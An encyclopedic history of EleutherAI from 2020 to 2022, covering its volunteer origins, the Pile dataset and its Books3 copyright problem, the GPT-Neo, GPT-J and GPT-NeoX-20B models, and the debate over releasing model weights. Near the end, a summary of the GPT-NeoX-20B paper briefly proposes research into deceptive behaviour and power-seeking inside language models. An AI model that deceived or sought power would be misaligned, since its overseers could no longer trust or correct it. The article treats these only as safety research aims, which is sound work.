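# EleutherAI from 2020 to 2022: the volunteer effort to replicate GPT-3 and the dispute over releasing it

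## How the collective formed, worked and nearly dissolved

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research institute, began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its first members were volunteers who wanted to build their own version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing program, and give it away. By February 2022 they had published a large training dataset, the Pile, and the models GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, the last of which was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Many of the volunteers thought that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous, and they argued that open models would help researchers make it safer. Others, at times including co-founder Connor Leahy, thought that publishing models could do harm.

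### GPT-3 in mid-2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next token in a text and can then write text of its own. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and developers measure training data by counting them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The file of trained parameters is called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its internals or alter it, while others can use it only on its owner's terms.

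OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. It could attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. OpenAI had published the weights of its predecessor, GPT-2, but kept GPT-3 on its own computers and gave outsiders access through an online interface, or API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back published weights.

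At first, hardly anyone could use GPT-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a free two-month private trial. In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that OpenAI was admitting selected applicants and planned to offer a paid subscription later that year. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and had announced an agreement to license GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI did not release the model's weights or training data.

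### A joke and a new server

On 3 July 2020, in Shawn Presser's Discord server TPU Podcast, Leahy posted a link to a new paper on training very large models and proposed to "give OpenAI a run for their money". Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically". EleutherAI's *FAQ* traces the group's origin to this exchange. According to a retrospective EleutherAI published a year later, the enthusiasts filled Presser's channels with their plans until they decided to move out, and they opened their own server, LibreAI, on 7 July. Both dates appear in accounts of the founding. Leahy, Gao and Sid Black are considered the founders. The members soon voted on a better name and chose "EleutherAI", from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

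Accounts of the founders' motives differ. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who later led the group, attributed the founding to independent researchers who felt that OpenAI's secrecy was stifling research on the capabilities, limits and biases of such models. She gave this account in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a United States Senate forum. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast interview, Leahy described bored hackers, stuck at home in the pandemic, who did not expect to get far and began to ask what they wanted from the project only once it started to work. The messages of July 2020 fit Leahy's version better. Biderman arrived after the server had opened, and her account probably describes what drew in people like her.

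Concern about safety came early. The FAQ credits Leahy with setting the group's direction on alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those more capable than today's, pursue what people intend.

### Computing power without money

Training a large model takes data, engineering and computing power, and Leahy called computing power the worst bottleneck. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The volunteers had no budget, but Leahy had standing access to TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning, which Google lent to researchers through its TensorFlow Research Cloud. He had used them in 2019 to try to copy GPT-2.

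Much of the loan consisted of "preemptible" chips, which Google could reclaim at any moment. The chips also required Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure and badly documented software library that took months of debugging. The group reported in an FAQ entry of 27 October 2020 that it had tried configurations of up to 100 billion parameters but had trained nothing larger than 1.3 billion to completion. Training a huge model to completion requires chips for months on end, much longer than starting one to test the code.

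Outsiders kept suggesting that supporters pool their home computers, as the Folding@home project does for protein research. EleutherAI gave three objections. Training requires processors to constantly exchange large amounts of data, which home connections handle badly. Even in theory, the group could not recruit enough contributors to exceed the computing power it already had. Existing schemes also had no defence against a participant who sent in corrupted results.

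Kyle Wiggers reported in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that by January 2021 the team had concluded that Google's chips would need at least two years to train a model like GPT-3. He also reported the solution, a deal with CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics processors (GPUs), the other main kind of chip for AI training. CoreWeave had approached the group in December, and Biderman announced the terms on the server on 2 January 2021. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale. EleutherAI would thank the company very publicly, publish the weights for anyone to use, and distil the model by training a smaller one to imitate it at lower running cost. Neither side would pay the other, and EleutherAI had already planned to distil the model and publish the weights.

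The arrangement was barter, and it benefited CoreWeave as well as EleutherAI. CoreWeave's customers would be able to use the model, and by Leahy's later account the volunteers also helped to test and debug the hardware the company was building. On 2 February 2022, a week before the weights became public, CoreWeave launched GooseAI, a paid service that ran GPT-NeoX-20B at prices a claimed 70 per cent below those of better-known interfaces (CoreWeave, 2022). CoreWeave owned GooseAI jointly with Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI.

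The work was also slow. The founders had hoped to publish as early as August 2021. By July their code could handle a model of 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed the machines they needed. Leahy told impatient members that each request for a date pushed it back by a week, and reminded them that everyone involved had a day job. Meanwhile, the group used its spare TPUs for GPT-J-6B.

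When CoreWeave's cluster was finally almost ready in the second half of 2021, the volunteers needed two weeks of trial and error to get its unfamiliar network running well. Nobody objected to starting the training run, so they went ahead. In their haste they had forgotten to provide enough disk space for the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a run saves along the way. Somebody had to move files to other storage by hand, and the run crashed more than once because nobody remembered to do it. The volunteers had also left the run's progress charts open to the public without announcing them, to see who would notice. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

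### Research in a public chat room

Those open charts fit the group's habits. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper by five members, called the method "science in the open", as distinct from open science, which usually means publishing the results. Anyone could join the server, and there was no formal membership. All conversations were open to visitors except those in a few channels for administrators and moderators. Members worked almost entirely in writing, with few calls, so newcomers in any time zone could catch up by searching a project's history.

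Most early participants came from outside academic machine learning. They were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and cleaning data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, stayed because it "cannot hurt to stick around" and within about five months had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, written papers and maintained the website. Shivanshu Purohit got a first stable job through friends made on the server and later became the institute's head of engineering.

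Projects had leaders, but nobody assigned them. Typically, a member got an idea from a new paper and ran the first experiments alone. If the results drew interest, the member recruited volunteers, asked for a share of the group's computing power and perhaps opened a dedicated channel, where others could also follow the work. A project therefore continued as long as someone chose to drive it. After the GPT-Neo models were trained, attention moved on and the group left them on its hard drives for months. It published them in March 2021 with little idea that anyone would care.

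Phang and colleagues listed several gains from working this way. Researchers elsewhere who had met the same technical problem would drop in with advice. The joking tone made people readier to share half-formed guesses and failed experiments, which journals rarely print. Members quickly turned ideas from the chat into experiments, which made the chat more serious. Phang and colleagues had also seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors within weeks. These are insiders' accounts, and they call the last point anecdotal. It is hard to say how many newcomers tried to contribute and then left. Still, a group of unpaid strangers trained what was, in February 2022, the largest language model whose weights anyone could download.

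The same authors acknowledged drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered late or failed to deliver, which slowed projects down. Rivals with more money could take an idea from a public channel and publish it first without credit, but the group accepted that risk. EleutherAI could deliberate before it published a model, but it could not vet every conversation in an open chat room for information that might do harm, so it relied on community norms there.

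Other open groups worked less publicly. BigScience, a large research collaboration, used an invitation-only Slack workspace, and LAION, which builds image datasets, had a second, private server for work that was not ready to show.

### The lull of 2022

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, activity on the server fell. From April to July, so little research came out under EleutherAI's name that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. EleutherAI later called the period its "identity crisis" and attributed it mainly to its leaders leaving for other employers, while the members who remained active worked mostly on projects based elsewhere. The decline led more people to leave, because they wanted to be where others were active.

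All three founders had taken other jobs. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an alignment research company, and Gao went to OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J. Louis Castricato set up CarperAI to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Within about eight months, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Its status was unclear even to those involved. Phang and colleagues described it in 2022 as a lab within EleutherAI, but by March 2023 EleutherAI was listing it among the organisations that people had left to found. Stability AI, the company associated with the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who had experience with image-generating models. It let them publish openly, but they gradually moved their work off the server. Biderman spent much of her time on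 BigScience, where she met several future contributors to EleutherAI, including Hailey Schoelkopf and the computer scientist Colin Raffel.

The departures stemmed from a lack of pay. Leahy had found that nobody can make unpaid people do boring work, and large models involve a great deal of it. Biderman came to a similar view because EleutherAI was teaching its members skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. In April 2022 the collective still had its shared hardware and public channels, but it had lost the few people who started projects. Because it depended on individual initiative, it had no way to replace them. The end of the GPT-NeoX-20B run probably made things worse by removing the one large task that had kept many of them working together.

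### From server to institute

Biderman turned down offers from companies that build language models. Over the summer of 2022 she drew up a plan to bring research back to the server, because she thought people came there to watch and talk to others doing serious work. She opened a channel for Pythia, a set of models designed for studying how a model changes during training, and persuaded two well-known members, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to run projects in public. She also helped current and former contributors find funding to work part-time for EleutherAI. Stability AI, which had drawn away many of the image researchers, gave critical support to the revival.

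The group also had to change its purpose. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth among public language models, the largest of which matched GPT-3 in size. Researchers no longer depended on volunteers for access to large models, so EleutherAI turned to the research it had wanted such models for, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model).

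In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute, because few people could keep up research on top of a forty-hour week. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Purohit would run the institute. Leahy and Black formally gave up their leadership roles, and Leahy took a seat on the board alongside Raffel. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed the funders as Stability AI, CoreWeave, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that the new legal form allowed the group to take money from companies such as Hugging Face.

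Salaries eased the problem but did not solve it. In early 2025 the institute had an annual budget of under $3 million, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring away its staff at three or four times their pay. Biderman had also refused a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status.

In late 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, a smaller group than the one it announced in 2023. It builds open tools and datasets, including the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It also studies how models learn and develops safeguards meant to keep working after a user retrains an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). Most of this work still happens on the public Discord server, although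 the institute now asks people who are learning about AI research mainly to watch. Those who want to take part can apply to its summer programme, the *Summer of Open AI Research*, which accepts applicants with no research experience.

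## The Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

OpenAI described GPT-3's design in enough detail for others to imitate it but did not release the training text, so the volunteers had to assemble their own. EleutherAI recalled that a brief look at ordinary web-crawl text convinced them that they needed something better.

### The Pile

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) collected 825 GiB of text, about 97 per cent of it English, from 22 sources. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.) They submitted their paper, *The Pile*, on 31 December 2020, and it went online the next day. The largest source, at 18 per cent, was a cleaned extract from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the rest was specialised text: biomedical papers (14 per cent), preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science (9 per cent), program code from GitHub (8 per cent), American court opinions, patents,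 chat logs, and emails that US investigators had collected from the energy company Enron. Most of the remainder came from books and from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they considered better. One pass over the Pile includes the Common Crawl extract once, the biomedical papers twice and Wikipedia three times, which increases the total from 825 GiB to 1,254 GiB. OpenAI had weighted GPT-3's data in a similar way.

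To find out whether the mix helped, they trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models of identical design: one on the Pile, one on the English part of CC-100 (a filtered version of Common Crawl) and one on raw Common Crawl. Each model got about 40 GB of text, from which the researchers had removed passages that overlapped with the tests. WikiText measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when that word makes sense only in the context of the whole passage. The last column covers held-out text from the Pile and gives the number of bits a model would need to encode each byte, a measure that does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens.

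| Training text | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | Bits per byte on the Pile (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 50.1% | 0.94 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 49.7% | 1.33 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 43.8% | 1.13 |

All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the differences come from the kind of text. The large gain on WikiText is less impressive because the Pile contains Wikipedia, and removing the test passages leaves the rest of the encyclopaedia, in the same style, in the training data. LAMBADA also favours the Pile, because its passages come from BookCorpus, a collection of books by unpublished authors, and the Pile includes an expanded version of that collection. Even so, the Pile led CC-100 on LAMBADA by only 0.4 points, too small a difference to mean anything, and CC-100 was slightly ahead on perplexity.

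The Pile's own test text favours a model trained on the Pile, but the detailed results still show where the gains lie. On GitHub code the Pile model needed 0.56 bits per byte against 1.65 for the CC-100 model, while on ordinary web text the figures were 1.00 and 1.09. Training on papers and code made a model much better at predicting both, with no visible harm elsewhere. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, and none was close to the size they had built the Pile for.

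EleutherAI's researchers were surprised that the model trained on raw Common Crawl, which did worst on the two standard tests, beat the one trained on CC-100 on the Pile's text. They suspected the cause was CC-100's filter, which loses a lot of variety by discarding pages that differ too much from Wikipedia. They also ran GPT-3 on the Pile through OpenAI's API and estimated that it was weakest on research papers, legal and patent text, and code. From this they predicted that a model of GPT-3's size would do significantly better at research and software tasks if trained on the Pile.

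### Books3, consent and copyright

Books3 made up 12 per cent of the mix. Shawn Presser, on whose Discord server the founders had met, made the dataset in 2020 from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated ebooks. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) credits the copy to The Eye, an archive website. Books3 was 101 GiB and held about 197,000 books, at an average of 538 KiB each. Gao and colleagues included books because they are among the few sources of long, coherent text.

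They were open about the problem. For each source they recorded whether the text was freely available online, whether they had obtained and used it within the host's terms of service, and whether its authors had agreed to such use or could reasonably have expected it. Adding each source's share of the mix to their classification gives the following:

| Status | Sources | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
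| Public, within the terms, with authors' consent | PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts, arXiv, court opinions, Stack Exchange, patents, Wikipedia, DeepMind's mathematics problems, Ubuntu chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, PhilPapers, US health-research grant abstracts | 46% |
| Public and within the terms, no consent | Common Crawl extract, GitHub, Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, Enron emails | 29% |
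| Public only | Books3, OpenWebText2 (the pages recommended on Reddit), OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2, YouTube subtitles | 25% |

So a quarter of the text the models were trained on came from sources that met neither of the stricter standards. Gao and colleagues argued that including these five sources did little further harm, because all were already widely used or easy to obtain. That argument is hard to accept for Books3, which Presser had announced only in October 2020.

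They based their legal defence on American fair-use law, arguing that non-commercial copying is fair use. They called their use transformative because the Pile is no substitute for the original works, and the originals are no use for training in their published form. They also argued that they had to copy whole works because models learn from connections across long stretches of text. The claim about non-commercial copying overstates the 1984 Supreme Court ruling they cited, Sony v. Universal, which only presumed such copying to be fair. The claim that the Pile is no substitute for the originals is also weak for books. Biderman and colleagues explained that they had shuffled the order of the documents but left the text of each one in sequence, so anyone who downloaded the Pile could extract a readable novel. Even if fair use covers training a model on a book, it may not cover distributing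 copies of the book. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that distributing other people's data may break copyright law. They published the code that built the Pile so that users could leave out components that were unlawful where they lived.

In August 2023 The Eye took Books3 down at the request of the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Authors had sued Meta the month before over its use of the dataset to train language models. That October, another group of authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

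In June 2025 EleutherAI and its collaborators released the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed text about nine times the size of the Pile. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it and found them competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power. The results suggested that developers could train at least small models competitively without pirated books.

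### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

EleutherAI released its first models trained on the Pile on 21 March 2021. These were the two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which their makers regarded as proofs of concept on the way to something far larger. OpenAI had trained smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the full one. According to *GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI's documentation page for its next model, the larger GPT-Neo scored 62.2 per cent on LAMBADA, compared with 67.1 per cent for OpenAI's version with 2.7 billion parameters and 63.6 per cent for its version with 1.3 billion. The larger GPT-Neo thus performed roughly like a GPT-3 half its size, although its training had taken about 40 per cent more computation than OpenAI's model of equal size.

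GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, closed most of that gap. Aran Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang did most of the work. By Komatsuzaki's account, he proposed the project and planned the design, while Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments. Wang used JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, and had far less trouble with it than the GPT-Neo team had with Mesh TensorFlow. The model trained on 402 billion tokens in about five weeks on a TPU v3-256, a cluster with 256 processor cores. It processed 151,000 tokens a second, slightly more than the larger GPT-Neo model had on the same hardware, even though that model was less than half its size. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, Komatsuzaki told a Twitter user that in principle any machine with a little more than 12 GB of memory could run the finished model.

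Wang and Komatsuzaki kept close to OpenAI's design but changed how the model handles word order. All these models are transformers, which calculate how much each token should draw on each earlier one by comparing two lists of numbers, one for each token. This comparison alone doesn't account for the tokens' positions, so GPT-3 learns a separate set of numbers for every position and adds it to the token there.

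GPT-J uses rotary position encoding instead. It takes the numbers in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is 10 degrees per position, tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and tokens at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050. The difference is 20 degrees in both cases. Because the comparison depends only on that difference, the distance between two tokens has the same effect wherever they occur in the text. Some pairs of numbers rotate quickly and others slowly, which lets the model register both short and long distances. GPT-J rotates only a quarter of the numbers. Komatsuzaki credited the method with slightly better performance.

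The other change saved time. Each layer of GPT-3 works in sequence: an attention step gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes the result. GPT-J gives both steps the same input and adds both outputs to it:

output = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x)

Developers have to split a large model across many chips, and the chips must pool their partial results after each step. When each layer's two steps run in parallel, the chips can pool once per layer instead of twice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that this raised training speed by 15 per cent in Wang's code, with no visible loss of quality early in training.

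On the four standard tests listed in its documentation, GPT-J scored within 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and beat it on one. GPT-J used about a quarter more computation, and neither developer had fully removed the test questions from the training data. Still, a project run mainly by two people had come close to reproducing one of OpenAI's mid-sized models a year after OpenAI described it.

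### GPT-NeoX-20B

GPT-NeoX-20B was more than three times the size of GPT-J and almost identical in design. Black and colleagues trained it on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs in CoreWeave's cluster. The run lasted 1,830 hours (about 76 days) and used 44 megawatt-hours of electricity.

They lacked the resources to try out different settings at that scale, so they chose a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) between those OpenAI had used for its models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. The paper's text and the model's documentation page, EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B*, both mistakenly give the rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵. The configuration file in the paper's appendix has the correct figure, 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, which lies between OpenAI's values.

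The team also replaced the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-J had used GPT-2's tokenizer, which inefficiently encoded the runs of spaces common in program code. A short function for computing Fibonacci numbers took 55 tokens with the old tokenizer and 39 with the new one. Across the Pile, the new tokenizer used about 10 per cent fewer tokens.

A coding mistake gave GPT-NeoX-20B's parallel attention and feed-forward steps separate layer normalisations, which rescale the numbers entering each step to a standard range. The two steps were supposed to share one normalisation, as in GPT-J. Nobody noticed until training was too far along to restart. Later experiments with small models found no difference in performance between the two designs.

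The volunteers had planned to publish at the end of 2021. But the model was still improving when it reached the end of the Pile, so they continued training it into a second pass. Most developers at the time trained on their data only once. Black and colleagues saw no rise in error on held-out text after the first pass. They had also left duplicate documents in the Pile, and they acknowledged that this might have hurt the model's performance, since several other groups had found that removing duplicates helps.

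It is not quite clear how many tokens the model was trained on in total. EleutherAI wrote in its second retrospective that training stopped after 400 billion tokens. According to the paper, the run took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens. The paper's figure is probably right, since it follows from settings in the configuration file.

EleutherAI announced the model on 2 February 2022 and published the weights on 9 February under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. EleutherAI (2022) described the week's delay as a thank-you to the donors of the computing power.

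When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it reported that the model did worse on standard language tests than FairSeq 13B, a smaller open-weight model from Meta. The weights had been spread over many GPUs during training, and a bug in the code that merged them into one file had lowered the model's scores. For the paper, the team tested the unmerged weights and found that GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and level on six. Even without the bug, it scored 53.5 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, against 55.4 for FairSeq 13B, and Black and colleagues could not say why. Months after the announcement, EleutherAI was still meeting people who thought the model had been a disappointment.

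### How close the models came to GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to several sizes of GPT-3 under names such as Curie and DaVinci, but did not publish their parameter counts. Leo Gao had matched the models' scores to those in OpenAI's paper and concluded that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci was the full 175-billion-parameter model. Black and colleagues tested all of these models zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt.

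| Zero-shot accuracy | GPT-J (6B) | Curie (6.7B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | DaVinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 51.8% | 50.5% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0% | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8% | 2.5% | 57.0% | 76.9% |

GPT-J was about level with Curie. GPT-NeoX-20B scored between Curie and DaVinci on every line. It was a little under halfway from Curie to DaVinci on LAMBADA and the science questions, and about a third of the way on HellaSwag and TriviaQA. This is roughly what would be expected from its size. Scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time a model's size is multiplied by the same factor, and on that scale 20 billion parameters is about a third of the way from 6.7 billion to 175 billion. EleutherAI had reproduced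 OpenAI's method, and its best model fell short of GPT-3 mainly because it was smaller.

GPT-NeoX-20B trailed DaVinci by 15 points on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, and larger models generally store more of them. It trailed by about 20 points on addition, though it beat Curie. The Pile includes a large set of arithmetic exercises, and researchers had found that GPT-J did best on sums that appeared often in its training data. The lead over Curie on addition therefore probably reflects training on similar problems more than a general ability to reason.

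Computing power gives another measure of the distance. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore needed about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens, needed about 1.45 × 10²², or 5 per cent of that. GPT-NeoX-20B needed about 5.7 × 10²², or 18 per cent, if it was trained on 472 billion tokens, and 15 per cent if it was trained on 400 billion.

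EleutherAI also used more training text relative to the size of its model. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and GPT-NeoX-20B on more than twenty. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that a ratio of about twenty makes the most efficient use of computing power and that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. EleutherAI had come close to that ratio by accident, by letting the training run continue.

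Small differences between these scores mean little. EleutherAI reported GPT-J's LAMBADA score as 69.7 per cent in the model's documentation and 68.3 per cent in the later paper. On one multiple-choice exam, the team found that scoring a model on the text of the right answer instead of its letter raised accuracy by about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

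The comparison also largely leaves out the ability that had made GPT-3 famous, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. With five examples, GPT-NeoX-20B's average score rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for FairSeq 13B. Black and colleagues could not afford to run the same tests on GPT-3, and the only five-example scores they had for it were other researchers' published results on a single exam. They also did not test GPT-NeoX-20B on programming, although they had made many of their design choices with code in mind.

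## The arguments for and against releasing the models

The dispute over releasing language models is older than EleutherAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce spam and false news. OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

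### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who copied it. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never used a transformer or Google's TPUs before. He worked on it for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600–800 on cloud services, while Google lent him the TPUs for free. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

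Leahy defended the plan in an 11,000-word essay and asked readers to change his mind. He spent an hour talking with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, who told him more about the possible dangers but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, persuaded him to keep the model back. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Publishing over OpenAI's objections would set a bad precedent, he argued, even if those objections were mistaken and GPT-2 was not dangerous. Leahy still stood by most of his essay.

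The copy also performed significantly worse than the original, as Leahy acknowledged in an *Addendum*, and it seems to have been weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. At first this made him more willing to release it, since a weak model could do little harm. He described his eventual decision as mostly symbolic, a sign of good faith.

In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, two master's students with no experience in language modelling published their own copy. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that a great many people could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model in November, as the last step of a staged release that it had continued even though larger models had come out since August.

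In *GPT-2 five years later*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that training a model of GPT-2's class by then cost around $20. He also quoted Clark's reflection that people can be right about a future risk but unlikely to get its timing right. Shlegeris's argument holds even if the timing is wrong, because its point was to form the habit early. The drawback is that researchers have to go without some harmless models in the meantime. Leahy helped found EleutherAI a year after withholding his GPT-2.

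### Release for the sake of safety research

EleutherAI explained its reasons for release in a June 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Its members took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a much larger version of existing language models, built without new scientific ideas. If so, researchers could learn about that system's dangers by studying its predecessors. They would need the weights to examine what happens inside a model. They would also need large models, because some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, hardly show up in small ones.

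GPT-3 had by then existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". Nobody knew when larger models would become that dangerous. Until then, researchers could do safety work on large models at little risk, and EleutherAI wanted researchers without much money to be able to do it too.

This argument depends on the size of the model. The group would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be capable of. That left open what the group would do with a model ten times the size of GPT-3.

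EleutherAI then argued that withholding its model would prevent little harm. It wrote that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper: "The only secret was that it was possible." The paper had shown that the design was simple and that spending more to make the model larger improved its results. Any well-funded organisation could use that knowledge, and OpenAI itself had estimated its lead over imitators at no more than six months. EleutherAI listed six other large models, from the United States, China and South Korea. It added that if volunteers with borrowed computers could build a GPT-3, almost anyone could.

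The list is better evidence than the remark about volunteers. EleutherAI never trained a model the size of GPT-3, and its difficulties showed that computing power was still scarce even though the method was public.

That scarcity is a problem for the argument, because published weights matter most to people who could not train such a model themselves, and these include spammers as well as academics. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would probably cause more than 99 per cent of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. The group offered no calculation for either of its 99 per cent figures. The second figure matters more, because releasing the weights makes sense only if the people who gain access can do much more good with them than harm.

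On disinformation, Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper to hire a troll farm than to use a language model. In a post, EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text". Society had not responded to faked photographs by banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation, and the group thought society should likewise respond to machine-written propaganda by studying it and developing defences. It suspected that companies were putting on a show of security, since selling access through an API cost them little and let them claim to be acting responsibly. Troll farms were unlikely to remain the cheaper option, though. In the same interview, Leahy described the falling price of convincing digital content as an inevitable trend.

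In the April 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues also argued that releasing the model would help safety research more than it helped the companies working hardest on more powerful AI. They reasoned that these companies already had better models and would learn little from this one. The companies also had far fewer researchers working on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities, and researchers elsewhere often had no large model to study.

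The paper proposed several lines of research. Interpretability researchers could look for deceptive behaviour inside a model before it caused harm. Others could try to use what a model has learned about human values to judge the behaviour of a second AI system, or have a model write out its reasoning so that people could check it. Researchers could also test whether the characters that a language model imitates are less inclined to seek power than systems trained to pursue a goal. Models could also help with alignment research itself, though the paper conceded that this might speed up work on making AI more powerful too.

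Black and colleagues were blunter about the companies that kept their models private. These companies wanted to keep using language models while stopping other people from using them, a position the paper said nobody should take seriously. It also argued that companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it does not answer OpenAI's point that nobody can take back published weights.

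The paper based its argument on the circumstances of this model and did not defend release in general. It urged other developers to think carefully about what they released, how and when. It also admitted that weights alone were not enough. Running the model took two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card, and retraining it took much more, so EleutherAI offered to help researchers find computing power.

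The claim that leading companies would gain little is less convincing for the Pile. A company with a better model has little use for a worse one, but it can add good text to the training data of any model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, used the Pile to train Jurassic-1, a commercial model about as large as GPT-3. Jurassic-1's developers confirmed this privately to Black and colleagues.

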